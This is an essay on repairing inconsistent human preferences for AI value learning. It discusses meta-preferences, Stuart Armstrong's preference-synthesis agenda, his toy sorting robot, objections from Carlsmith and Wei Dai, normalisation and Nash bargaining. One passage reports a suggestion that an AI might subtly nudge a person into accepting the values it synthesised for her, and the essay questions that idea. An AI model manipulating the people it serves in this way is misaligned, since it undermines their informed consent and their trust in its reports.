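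The order in which the self-torturer considers the settings seems to matter. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each step once he has taken it, blames the pain on an old injury, and expects no more offers. He seems rational every time he turns the dial, even though he ends in agony. By contrast, a fully informed self can see the whole dial. He can compare setting 0 with setting 200, and setting 200 with setting 400, where the differences in pain are large enough to feel. If he finds setting 200 with $2 million better than both 0 and 400, he knows roughly where to stop, but he still prefers 201 to 200.

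The philosopher Erik Carlson proposes a rule for choosing a single setting from such comparisons: the self-torturer should take the latest setting that he prefers to every earlier one. In the example where each step adds 3 units of pain and money worth 1, the rule selects setting 3, because setting 4 is the first that seems worse than setting 0. Yet setting 3 is 6 units worse than setting 0. The rule doesn't count this loss because it relies on his comparisons, which leave out the pain he overlooks. An informed self who gave weight to that pain would stay at 0, while one who cared only about differences he could feel would go to 3, and no further fact about the current would settle which of them was right.

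Both would still refuse setting 1000. But an extrapolation would take him there if it moved in small steps and required only that the man at each setting approve of the next. The Mahatma Armstrong sequence has the same fault, though its steps also change what the person values. To keep the large difference, the procedure has to let him compare states that are far apart and give those comparisons enough weight to override some of the small ones.

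## Preferences about one's own preferences

People often know which of their desires they would like to be rid of. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. His best-known case is a drug addict who hates his craving. Whatever he does, he goes against something he wants, but he would rather not act on the craving. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict he calls a *wanton*, who has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

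Wanting to have a desire is also different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but who has no wish to take the drug. Someone acting for him should keep the drug from him, even if they gave him the craving.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. Coherent extrapolated volition takes meta-preferences into account, because it asks what people would want if, among other things, they were more the people they wished they were. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve but would repudiate that wish. Suppose his hatred has a strength of 20 and his wish to be free of it has a strength of 3. If an AI counts the two as reasons for and against the murder, the hatred far outweighs the wish. But the wish is about whether the hatred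 should count at all. If the AI lets the wish decide that, it gives the hatred no weight, however strong the hatred is.

The same reasoning applies to harmless desires. Gareth mildly enjoys watching snooker on television, but he wishes he were a more serious person who spent his evenings reading history. If extrapolation removes whatever a person would disown, it removes his enjoyment of snooker along with Fred's hatred. Small preferences are especially likely to be removed this way because many meta-preferences are general, and few people ever form a meta-preference that protects a small preference. For example, a woman who wishes she were less fussy may be thinking of the scenes she makes in restaurants, but her wish also covers her preferences for warm plates and blue front doors.

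Some meta-preferences protect small tastes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, and suggests that a person might want to be able to follow different tastes at different times.

Ruth could use a meta-preference to choose which of her preferences about the flats to drop. She would drop the slight preference if she doesn't want to be someone who chooses a home for its kitchen, but keep it if she would rather be less bothered by noise. Wanting only to be consistent would not help her choose.

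### Armstrong's plan for one person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong gave meta-preferences a more definite role in a 2019 research agenda. He wants an AI to build a person's utility function from the preferences she has at around one moment. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. The AI does most of this work, but people have to give it the right assumptions.

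The AI starts by finding the person's *partial preferences*, Armstrong's term for comparisons in her mental models between two situations that differ in only one respect. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". He looks for preferences in people's heads because he had argued earlier that behaviour alone cannot reveal them. The same behaviour could come from a competent person who wants one thing or a bungling person who wants another. He accepts that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a choice that nothing in nature forces us to make.

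People have at most a few such comparisons in mind at once, so the AI also works out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions, which Armstrong calls *one-step hypotheticals*. He keeps them short because a long story might give her a preference she didn't have. The AI weights each partial preference by how strongly she holds it compared with her others. Armstrong would lower the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious. She may lose some local preferences as a result, but this would not affect the man's wish for his grandmother's poem at the New Year's dinner, because the dinner is familiar to him.

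Next, the AI groups similar preferences and extends them to new situations. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft in general. This step is riskier for the poem. If the AI groups it with family traditions, it may conclude that a carol would do just as well. Armstrong's own example is a preference for "natural" products, which may stop making sense in a very different world. He would then fall back on what people associate with the word, such as being healthy, traditional and non-polluting. That suits most people who buy natural products, but not a man who buys natural wood only because he likes knots in his floorboards.

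The AI then adds the preferences together according to their weights. Armstrong thinks most contradictions leave room for compromise, and suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. For some preferences about what kind of person to be (*identity preferences*), he suggests using something close to the lowest score instead of the sum. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5, but the second pair has a higher minimum. This makes it harder to sacrifice a minor part of someone's identity for a major one.

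The AI first combines meta-preferences with each other, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes this as sorting preferences into levels and working from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower-level one. Armstrong says that a vague desire to fit some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

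He also lets meta-preferences determine whether moral preferences should count for more than selfish ones. According to *moral as a preference label*, people who give moral preferences priority are expressing a meta-preference about everything they label "moral", and designers should not build that priority in by hand. Many meta-preferences are also conditional. One example in *conditional meta preferences* is wanting to stop believing in a cause if acting on it leads to disaster. Gareth's wish to be serious may have an unspoken condition too, such as that seriousness doesn't make him miserable.

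*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that several common methods of training AI systems assume that a utility or reward function models human preferences well. Armstrong, by contrast, thinks human preferences are very far from forming a utility function, but he wants to construct one because he expects it to stay stable when an agent modifies itself. He fears that without one, people's values may drift until they happen to reach a stable state, which might not be a good one.

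### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong wants an adequate result and thinks looking for an elegant one could be dangerous, because genuine preferences might be lost. This favors local preferences such as the wish for the poem, which a search for compact descriptions tends to drop. He also mentions an argument that inconsistent preferences need not leave people much worse off. If that is right, there is less reason to discard details to make preferences consistent.

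But people may want elegance themselves. Armstrong describes a clash between two meta-preferences that someone might hold about equally strongly, "I want a simple moral system" and "value is fragile and needs to be preserved". By "fragile", he means that leaving out part of what people care about could ruin the rest. Someone who holds both wants a short list of values that still includes everything important.

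The wish for simplicity is itself simple, so if it gives extra weight to simple preferences, it also gives extra weight to itself and could grow until it dominates. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself. Armstrong tries to prevent such loops by starting from a fixed method of combining preferences, which meta-preferences can change only in certain ways, and by letting each meta-preference apply only to preferences below it. A person may ask for simple preferences to get extra weight but not, at this stage, for the final utility function to be simple.

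These rules don't cover every case. Armstrong points out that people tend to reject values just because someone has imposed them. If an AI announces "this is what you really prefer", most people will say no. He treats this as a weak meta-preference that nearly everyone has, but if the AI took it literally, no result would be acceptable. He suggests involving the person in the construction, and adds that if the result seems safe enough, people might want the AI to nudge her subtly towards accepting it. One commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let her change the result, since she would trust it less if she discovered the manipulation. The commenter seems right, particularly about small preferences, because if the person objects that the AI has forgotten the poem, putting it back is easy.

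Armstrong also gives a reason to expect small preferences to be satisfied once they are in the utility function. He imagines a future with the energy of billions of galaxies. Most desires give diminishing returns, so at some point it becomes easier to do a little for a tiny preference than to do more for a large one. But this argument doesn't apply to a preference that the AI has already removed, and Armstrong's worked example shows two ways that can happen.

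### A robot that sorts cubes and eggs

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot can pick them up from a conveyor belt, put them on the floor or drop them into bins. In the example, sloppy training has left it with a jumble of preferences of different weights.

| The robot's preference | Original weight | Weight after two meta-preferences |
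|---|---|---|
| Cube in the cube bin rather than the egg bin | 20 | 19 |
| Cube in the cube bin rather than on the floor | 12 | 11 |
| Cube on the floor rather than in the egg bin | 12 | 11 |
| Cube on the floor rather than on the belt | 2 | 0 |
| An object on the belt not moving a step further along | 1 | 0 |
| Cube or egg on one floor tile rather than another | 0.001 | Already set aside |

The robot has the same preferences about eggs in bins and on the floor as it has about cubes, but each has a weight 3 lower. It prefers cubes on the floor to cubes on the belt with a weight of only 2, so it has no matching preference for eggs.

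The weights do not quite fit together. If the floor is at 0 and the two bins are equally far above and below it, a gap of 20 between the bins puts each of them 10 from the floor, but the robot's other preferences put them 12 away. Armstrong's results match a version of least squares in which each squared miss also counts in proportion to the preference's weight. If *v* is the value of putting a cube in the right bin, this means minimising

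$$20(2v-20)^2+12(v-12)^2+12(v-12)^2,$$

which gives *v* ≈ 10.46. The figure for eggs is 8.60. This version is harder on slight preferences than ordinary least squares, because it costs less to miss them. With Ruth's strengths of 5, 5 and 1, it would put the river flat 6.86 above the station flat, instead of 2.67.

The preferences about floor tiles never reach that stage. Armstrong gives the robot a preference between every two tiles, and his definition allows these preferences to be circular. He expects machine learning to find that the tiles are practically equivalent and to ignore the differences. He acknowledges that he added some noise by hand and that he is only asserting that an algorithm would recognise it.

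Whether these preferences are noise is debatable. Armstrong defines them so that the robot always gives the same answer about the same two tiles, which makes them weak but stable. If they formed a ranking, keeping them at 0.001 would almost never stop the robot from sorting a cube correctly. Discarding them would then be like discarding Ruth's liking for a blue front door.

The robot also has two meta-preferences. One, with a weight of 1, is to treat cubes and eggs symmetrically. This moves each weight by 1 toward its counterpart, so the 20 for cubes becomes 19 and the matching 17 for eggs becomes 18. Applying the same formula to the new weights gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs. These two results would be equal if the meta-preference had a weight of 1.5 or more.

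The other meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Two of the remaining preferences, with weights of 2 and 1, do not involve the bins. The meta-preference is strong enough to reduce both to zero, so the robot no longer cares about the belt.

In this example, a meta-preference subtracts its strength from the preferences it opposes. If Fred's wish to be free of his hatred has a strength of 3, it reduces the hatred from 20 to 17, which still leaves Steve in danger. If Gareth's wish to be serious also has a strength of 3 and his liking for snooker has a strength of 1, the wish eliminates the liking. The rule therefore removes a weak preference that nobody needed to remove, but fails in the kind of case that made meta-preferences attractive. It also subtracts the full amount from every preference the wish covers, so a single wish with a strength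 of 2 could eliminate a thousand preferences that each had a strength of 2.

Armstrong offers the robot only as an illustration, and his agenda doesn't commit him to subtraction. An AI could instead halve the weight of any preference the person disowns. Gareth would then keep half his liking for snooker, but Fred's hatred would still have a weight of 10, which is large. The two cases differ because Fred's desire would kill somebody, and neither rule takes that into account. To stop Fred and spare Gareth, an AI would have to consider what each desire leads to as well as whether its owner endorses it.

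Removing the belt preferences does fix an odd result. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else, so Armstrong's method sets the average value of the belt positions, counting the exit, to zero. This makes an egg at the start of the belt worth +2, as if the robot liked having it there. Armstrong thinks it would make more sense for the value to start at 0 and fall by 1 with each step.

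But the belt preferences also had a use. Armstrong imagines that strange objects begin to arrive, some alive and some floating in the air, and that the robot can press a button to stop them. With its belt preferences, the robot loses 4.44 whenever a cube leaves the room on the belt and 2 whenever an egg does. It can't tell whether the strange objects count as cubes or eggs, so a cautious robot has a reason to press the button. Without those preferences, it loses nothing by ignoring the objects. Two slight preferences that hardly affected ordinary sorting would have mattered a good deal in a situation nobody had planned for. A person who disowns her small preferences is likewise judging them by the situations she has met so far.

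Finally, Armstrong considers a meta-preference about the method itself. The robot's answers vary a little with how someone phrases the question, and it might want each weight reduced by its standard deviation. This would lower the two values to 9 and 8.40. Armstrong blends these with the earlier values according to the weight of the meta-preference relative to a default weight that somebody has to choose for his standard method. The reduction again takes proportionally more from slight preferences. One with an average weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 disappears, while one with a weight of 20 and a standard deviation of 5 still has 15 left.

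### Why should the higher preference win?

Carlsmith, who doubted that different ways of informing a person would lead to the same values, also questions the priority given to meta-preferences. Suppose someone wants his co-worker to suffer and also wants not to have that desire. Most accounts of idealisation would remove the first desire and keep the second. Carlsmith points out that both are just desires, and asks why the second should take priority because it is about the first. If a person's attitudes about procedure determine how to idealise her, and that procedure is then used to judge all her other attitudes, her attitudes about procedure have an authority that nobody has justified.

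Gary Watson raised a similar objection to Frankfurt in "Free Agency" (1975). He argued that adding desires about desires to a conflict increases the number of competing desires but does not explain why any of them should count as what the person really wants. Frankfurt had already given a partial answer in his 1971 article. He thought a person could identify decisively with one of her desires, and that this commitment would settle the question at every higher level. This describes the unwilling addict well, but Gareth has made no such commitment. He just sometimes feels that he ought to be reading about the Hanseatic League.

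One might also defend meta-preferences because they usually take more into account. The addict wants to be rid of his craving because he has seen what the drug does to his work and his marriage, and the craving itself doesn't reflect either. On this defense, his meta-preference has authority because it rests on a wider view of his life, and some meta-preferences don't. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery out of sympathy, but he thinks himself wicked for it and wishes he were the sort of boy who does what he has been taught is right. That boy would turn Jim in, so Huck's sympathy is a better guide than his meta-preference.

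Carlsmith also worries that if a person's present views about procedure decide everything else, nothing can correct those views when they are mistaken. In practice, people correct such views all the time. Someone who endorses a way of reasoning about ethics may find that it requires her to give up something she cherishes, and may decide that the reasoning was at fault. Gareth might do the same if he saw a full list of everything he would give up by becoming serious. Snooker alone might not change his mind, but snooker, the pub quiz and his collection of terrible jokes together might.

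Armstrong's scheme doesn't directly allow this. Meta-preferences can lower the weight of ordinary preferences, but not the reverse. He does want people to check the finished utility function against broader standards, mainly to make sure it isn't a disaster. That check would probably catch a utility function that left everyone lonely but miss one that left out snooker.

Asking what Gareth would endorse after idealisation doesn't help much, because almost any process can produce a person who approves of it. If the process turns him into someone who reads history every night, he will approve of having lost his interest in snooker, and if it makes him more easy-going, he will be glad he kept it. Carlsmith gives a more extreme case, in which someone is brainwashed into caring only about paperclips and afterwards believes the brainwashing was enlightening.

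The worry also applies to the wish to be consistent. Many accounts require the idealised person to be consistent, whatever she has to give up. Carlsmith asks why consistency isn't just one more thing she cares about, to weigh against the rest. He thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency, though he doesn't say it there. For Ruth, the question is how much she would give up for a consistent ranking. She might happily give up a preference about kitchens, but someone with a thousand small inconsistencies might reasonably keep most of them and fix only the ones that cause trouble.

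### Wei Dai's doubts and Armstrong's replies

In comments on Armstrong's posts, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI, objected to the step that extends partial preferences to new situations. Dai values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. He thought this was a hard philosophical problem that standard machine learning could not solve, and that an AI might first have to learn how people do philosophy. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it, but he thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage, where the AI works out what the person's concepts refer to. He also wasn't sure that the AI needed to extend partial preferences to every situation before combining them.

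Dai also objected that the scheme seems to assume there are no moral truths independent of what people want, and that it could go badly wrong if there are. For example, if the true moral theory is that people should maximise total pleasure minus pain, an AI that used most of the universe's resources to satisfy everyone's assorted preferences would waste nearly all of those resources. Dai would call that a terrible outcome. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a particular moral theory if given compelling reasons, but that moral realism seemed less coherent the more he worked on the subject. He was also willing to add some realist assumptions, because he expected them to shift the result only slightly, from one adequate outcome to another.

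That reply works better for small preferences than for large ones. If the universe is as rich as Armstrong expects, providing warm plates would use almost none of its resources, even if the correct theory ranks other uses of the oven higher. But Dai was worried about most of the universe, and if his example is true, an outcome that meets Armstrong's standard of adequacy could be far from adequate. They disagree about how likely that is, and neither gave the other much reason to change his view.

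Dai objects to the use of meta-preferences because he thinks many people have terrible ones, though he would worry less if Armstrong applied the scheme to someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. Even reasonable meta-preferences differ from person to person and would lead to different values, which can't all be right if there are moral truths. Armstrong answered that he would give more weight to a person's ordinary preferences when her meta-preferences are terrible, and that he was working on how to deal with meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant.

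This would help Huckleberry Finn, and probably Gareth. But somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and people will usually think their own are fine. Armstrong wants to avoid imposing an outside standard on people, but this reply seems to require one. He might be able to rely on the person's other meta-preferences, such as a wish not to act on ignorance, but someone with terrible meta-preferences may not have that wish.

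Dai thought that even MacAskill's meta-preferences would be hard to extract, because MacAskill works out his values by doing philosophy. An AI would have to learn from him how to do philosophy, and nobody knows how to teach a machine that. Armstrong said one could simulate MacAskill until he found a good method, or look for a method he would accept. Armstrong's own scheme would more likely produce something less satisfying. MacAskill would see roughly why the AI had built it that way, but would find parts of it ad hoc. Armstrong was content with this, since he only wanted an adequate result. A person's small preferences are likely to be among the ad hoc parts, and a philosopher asked to improve the result might well start by removing them.

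Dai's underlying fear was that people would fix their values permanently before they knew how to think about them. He hoped for either a breakthrough in philosophical method or enough international coordination to remove the pressure to hurry. Armstrong expects human preferences to become stable soon in any case, and would rather start from a decent synthesis than leave the result to drift. If Armstrong is right about the timing, it matters a great deal when the AI asks its questions. Gareth's enthusiasm for seriousness may last only until the World Championship in April, but if the AI consults him in January, he could lose his interest in snooker permanently.

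## Which large differences in value should be kept

Iris is moving to a flat with room for only one of three things: her piano, an exercise bike, or a trunk of letters that her mother wrote from Kenya. She prefers the piano to the bike by 6, the bike to the letters by 4, and the letters to the piano by 1. These preferences form a cycle, so a complete ranking has to reverse at least one. She could reasonably keep the two larger differences and take the piano, but strength is only one way to decide which of her preferences matters most.

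### Four tests that disagree

The strength of a preference clearly matters. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that a theory that only counted satisfied desires would treat a good job as no better for someone than a new bicycle, however much more she wanted the job. If strength decides which preference to drop, Iris should drop her preference for the letters over the piano.

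She might instead ask which preferences are stable under reflection. Suppose her preference for the piano over the bike is strongest after a concert and fades when she remembers that she hasn't played since March. Her other two preferences don't change however long she thinks. By the test of stability, she should drop her preference for the piano over the bike.

Another test is how many of her other preferences depend on each one. She wants the bike because she is recovering from a knee operation, and she has chosen walking boots, a flat near the hills and a holiday with her son assuming she will get fit. A cellist hopes to visit on Thursdays if she keeps the piano. Nothing else depends on whether she prefers the letters to the piano, so this test gives the same result as comparing the strength of her preferences.

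Finally, she can consider how much she would lose by choosing wrongly. Suppose the strengths measure what she loses for each year she spends with the wrong thing. If she gives up the piano for the bike and regrets it, she can buy another piano within a year, so she loses 6. If she gives up the bike for the letters and regrets it, she can replace the bike just as quickly, so she loses 4. But she can't replace her mother's letters. If she gives them up for the piano and regrets it for 25 years, she loses 1 a year, or 25 in total.

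| Preference | Strength | On reflection | Other preferences that depend on it | Cost of dropping it by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano over bike | 6 | Fades | 1 | 6 |
| Bike over letters | 4 | Stays | 3 | 4 |
| Letters over piano | 1 | Stays | 0 | 25 |

To limit how bad a mistake could be, she should drop her preference for the bike over the letters, which leaves the letters ranked first. So for each of her three preferences, there is at least one test under which she should drop it.

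None of the tests is reliable by itself. The strength of a preference can change with how someone asks about it, as it did for Hannah's mug and jug, and its stability depends on which way Iris reflects. Dependence measures how much rearranging a change would cause, which isn't the same as how much a preference is worth. A gambler may have arranged his job and friendships around the racetrack even if gambling is worth little to him. If Iris considered only how bad a mistake would be, she would never throw away anything irreplaceable, including forty years of shopping lists, so she has to multiply that by the chance that she is making a mistake. Even when she can't settle the other tests, this one gives her a reason to give up first whatever she could get back.

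### A scale for "large"

Iris can compare her own preferences with each other, but comparing them with anyone else's requires a shared scale, which utility functions don't provide.

One can create a common scale by making some statistic the same for everybody. The simplest method sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively favour *variance normalisation*, which equalises the spread of each person's scores instead. If someone's utilities have mean μ and standard deviation σ, her new score for option *x* is

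$$\frac{u(x)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

They argue for variance normalisation from a principle of *equal say*, on which no person or moral theory should get more influence just because of how somebody chose its units. (They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is true.) Suppose Ann and Bill each score ten films. Ann gives nine films 10 and one film 0, while Bill gives one film 10 and nine films 0, so their tastes are mirror images. Amartya Sen once mentioned a rule that amounts to equalising the distance between the average and the worst option. That distance is 9 for Ann and 1 for Bill, so the rule would make Bill's gap between 0 and 10 count for nine times as much as Ann's. Variance normalisation treats the two gaps as equal.

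It is also generous to local preferences. Suppose someone cares only about whether the outcome falls in some group, and that the group contains a share *p* of all possible outcomes. After normalisation, the gap between being in the group and being outside it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The gap is 2 for someone who cares about half of the outcomes, and about 10 for someone who cares about one outcome in a hundred, such as a man who cares only about a poem at one dinner. This seems fair, since he has no other use for his influence. But it makes the size of his preference depend on how one counts outcomes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord count them by the probabilities the person deciding would have given them before seeing any evidence, which few people could work out.

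Normalising within each choice as it comes up would be much easier, but every method of this kind can provably recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. When there are only two options, normalising gives every voice that has a preference a gap of the same size. The method then becomes a majority vote, which can produce a cycle even if every voice is consistent. A method for deciding which large differences to keep should not create new cycles.

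Normalisation also has to be applied at the right level. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord speculate that it could help a government weigh goods it can't otherwise compare, such as people's welfare and the environment, by giving each equal consideration. But if we normalised every concern in one person's life, her faint liking for warm plates would count as much as her love for her children. It is plausible that people should have equal say, but that doesn't mean each of a person's concerns should.

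Some people may really care more than others. Philosophers use the term *utility monster* for someone whose preferences are so strong that they would outweigh everybody else's. Normalising reduces his influence, which seems fair, but if his preferences really are that strong, it also shrinks some large differences that are real.

Greaves and Lederman think that at least some comparisons of well-being between people are factual. If Donald gives $5 to a malaria charity, and a child gets a mosquito net as a result, Donald loses far less than the child can expect to gain. A theory that equates well-being with pleasure might explain this by comparing brain states. A theory based on preferences has only Donald's ranking and the child's, with no obvious way to compare them.

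One proposal is to ask about *extended preferences*, which are preferences about being one person or another. You might prefer being Makena eating meat, with her tastes, to being Laurence eating fish, with his. Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense, but they see only bad ways to build a theory on them. Such a theory could conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons unsettled, or tie preferences to well-being in an oddly indirect way. People's extended preferences would also differ, and a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), argues that combining them raises a problem like the one in Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem.

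We can see that the child's gain exceeds Donald's loss without a precise scale. The difficulty of comparing preferences matters much more when Colin slightly wants the high street to be quiet and someone else slightly wants to park there.

### Slight at the margin, large in total

Nadia talks to her sister on the telephone about a hundred times a year. Suppose *x* conversations a year are worth

$$10\ln(x)$$

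to her. If she misses one of the hundred, she loses 10 ln(100) − 10 ln(99), which is about 0.1. If she misses 99 of them, she loses 10 ln(100) − 10 ln(1), or about 46. (The formula makes losing the last conversation infinitely bad, but that is a quirk of logarithms and not a discovery about sisters.)

Now suppose a television quiz is worth 0.2 to her every time, and she watches it whenever it clashes with a call. Someone who recorded her choices would conclude that she slightly prefers the quiz, which is true on each of those evenings. But a hundred quizzes are worth only 20 to her, less than the calls are worth in total. If an adviser had to remove one of the two from her life and relied on her record, he would mistakenly remove the calls.

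Her choices would change as the calls became scarce. At fifty calls a year, one more call is worth about as much to her as the quiz, and below that she would start to choose the call with her sister. The record contains no such choices because she has never been short of calls. Many slight preferences might be like this, since people rarely have to choose between having some of a good thing and having none.

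Unlike the self-torturer's preferences, Nadia's don't form a cycle. Each loss is a little worse than the one before, and they add up to the total. Valuing every missed call at 0.1, as if it were the first, puts the loss from 99 of them at about 10, less than a quarter of the actual loss. A repair method that discards many small preferences can make the same error if it measures them all at the start. Iris's preference for the letters over the piano may be slight only because she also has her mother's photographs and ring. If the method gets rid of those too, the letters become much more valuable, so it should measure the remaining preferences again after each deletion.

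### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* contains the best-known argument for keeping an apparently minor part of what people care about. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of making discoveries without making any, and one that makes discoveries but has no experiences. He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless.

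In a LessWrong post summarising another of Yudkowsky's essays, MinibearRex (2013) says that people don't want to get bored with breathing but do want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game, even if the colours change. In daily life, boredom is often slight. Suppose a woman's favourite song is worth 10 to her on the first play, and each repeat is worth 1% less than the one before. She would hardly notice the drop to 9.9 on the second play. Other songs are worth 7.5 each to her on average.

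| Number of songs played | Her favourite, over and over | Different songs | Her favourite, as counted by a mind without boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 182 | 150 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

Leaving out her boredom does no harm over twenty plays of the song, but over a thousand it leaves her 6,500 worse off. The loss keeps growing after that because the repeats are never worth more than 1,000 in total, and the mind without boredom never notices the problem.

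This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a preference can matter little in most choices and still be essential. It also shows that his conclusion depends on how hard an agent pursues the remaining values. A disc jockey with no sense of boredom would be annoying, but listeners could turn off the radio. Nearly all value is lost only if whoever has the incomplete values also has the power to decide everything.

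Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently clever mind would not necessarily avoid such a dull result, because it has no reason to count the result as a mistake if its values are satisfied. He grants that exploring is useful to almost any agent, but thinks most possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend nearly all their time on the best thing they had found. He sees wanting novelty for its own sake as a peculiarity that evolution gave to humans.

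The essay doesn't show that every small preference is worth saving. Yudkowsky says that not every loss would destroy all value, but he gives no general way to tell which losses would. The songs suggest a test. We can imagine someone who lacks the preference pursuing all the others as far as possible, and ask how bad the result would be. Losing the liking for blue front doors would give us a world with other doors. Losing boredom would be far worse, because so many other things lose their value when they are endlessly repeated.

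He also observes that lost values don't come back, because no one is left who wants them back. This makes extrapolation riskier than clearing out a house. Iris will be sorry if she throws away the letters and still wants them, but nobody will complain if an extrapolation removes her wish for them.

### A sum and a bargain

Giving slight preferences a low weight can have the same effect as discarding them. Suppose a woman cares a lot about her children's welfare and a little about her garden, and she has to choose between two ways of organising her life.

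| Option | Children | Garden | Sum, with the garden weighted 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 99 |

The sum picks P, so the garden gets nothing. It would get nothing with any weight below 1.

*Nash bargaining*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for two people making a deal, multiplies the parties' gains instead. A party's gain is how much better it does than it would without an agreement, and the option with the highest product wins. If no agreement means (0, 0), Q wins, with a product of 99 against 0. Changing the units doesn't affect the choice, since counting the garden in thousandths multiplies both products by a thousand. So the method needs no common scale of strength, but for the same reason its result doesn't reflect how slight her interest in the garden is.

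The idea of bargaining within one person has some use in psychology. In *Reason-Based Choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) suggest that people who have no single criterion for ranking their options choose as if they were settling a bargain with themselves, and use this to explain why people tend to pick a middle option. There is also evidence that people find Nash's approach fair. When participants in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) considered how to combine the preferences of several groups, they strongly preferred the recommendations of the product to those of the sum. That is good evidence about groups of people, who can reasonably resent getting nothing, but the woman may not feel that she owes a share to a garden, which can't resent anything.

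The serious objection is that every whim gains a veto. Suppose option R gives the children 1 and the garden 1. Its product is 1, so it beats P, and she would sacrifice 99% of her children's welfare for some tomatoes. An option that leaves any concern with nothing, however silly the concern, loses to any option that gives every concern at least a little. Coherent extrapolated volition also makes it easier to block an outcome than to demand one, but blocking still requires some agreement. Lowering a concern's weight doesn't remove its veto, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

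Letting her choose by lottery does help. If she can choose P with probability *q* and R otherwise, the expected results are 1 + 99*q* for the children and 1 − *q* for the garden. The plain product is highest when *q* is 49.5%, which still costs the children about half of what they could have had. But if the children have 99% of the weight and the garden has 1%, she should maximise

$$(1+99q)^{0.99}\,(1-q)^{0.01},$$

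which gives a *q* of about 99%. The garden then costs the children only about 1%, which seems about right for a small concern.

However, lotteries create a new inconsistency. Garrabrant (2022), who recommends Nash bargaining and related techniques, titles one post "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational", meaning that it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose the only options are (100, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a product of 0, but a coin toss between them has expected values of 50 and 0.5, whose product is 25. The woman therefore prefers the toss to either of its results, and once the coin has landed she would like to toss it again.

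She can avoid this by bargaining once. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that, apart from ties, any outcome in which no party could gain without another losing is also the outcome of maximising some weighted sum. She could settle on a bargain, find the weights that match it, and use those weights from then on. If the bargain is Q rather than P, the garden's weight has to be more than 1, so a point of gardening counts for more than a point of her children's welfare. Armstrong adds that every method of this kind is vulnerable to lying and affected by irrelevant options, unless it lets one party dictate. The lying can be self-deception, since people sometimes exaggerate to themselves how much they love gardening.

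### One per cent of the weight

Money and time are easier to share than a choice between P and Q. Suppose the garden has 1% of the weight and the woman has 100 hours to divide, with *a* hours going to her children and *b* to the garden. If the value of time is logarithmic in both cases, she maximises

$$0.99\ln a+0.01\ln b,\qquad a+b=100.$$

At the best split, another hour adds the same value in either place. So 0.99/*a* = 0.01/*b*, and the garden gets 1 hour, or 1%. If value is instead linear in the hours spent on each, every hour adds 0.99 with the children and 0.01 in the garden, so the garden gets none.

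The share changes again if only one of the two has diminishing returns.

| Value of time with children | Value of time in garden | Garden's hours out of 100 | Garden's hours out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 1 | 10 |
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 1 | 901 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Out of a thousand hours, a concern with 1% of the weight can get nine tenths of the time or only 36 seconds, depending on which concerns have diminishing returns. Armstrong's argument that a rich enough future would satisfy even tiny preferences assumes that the large ones have diminishing returns. A single large concern without diminishing returns would take nearly everything. The argument also assumes that the resource can be divided, and spending three or four nights a year in the station flat would be little comfort to Ruth.

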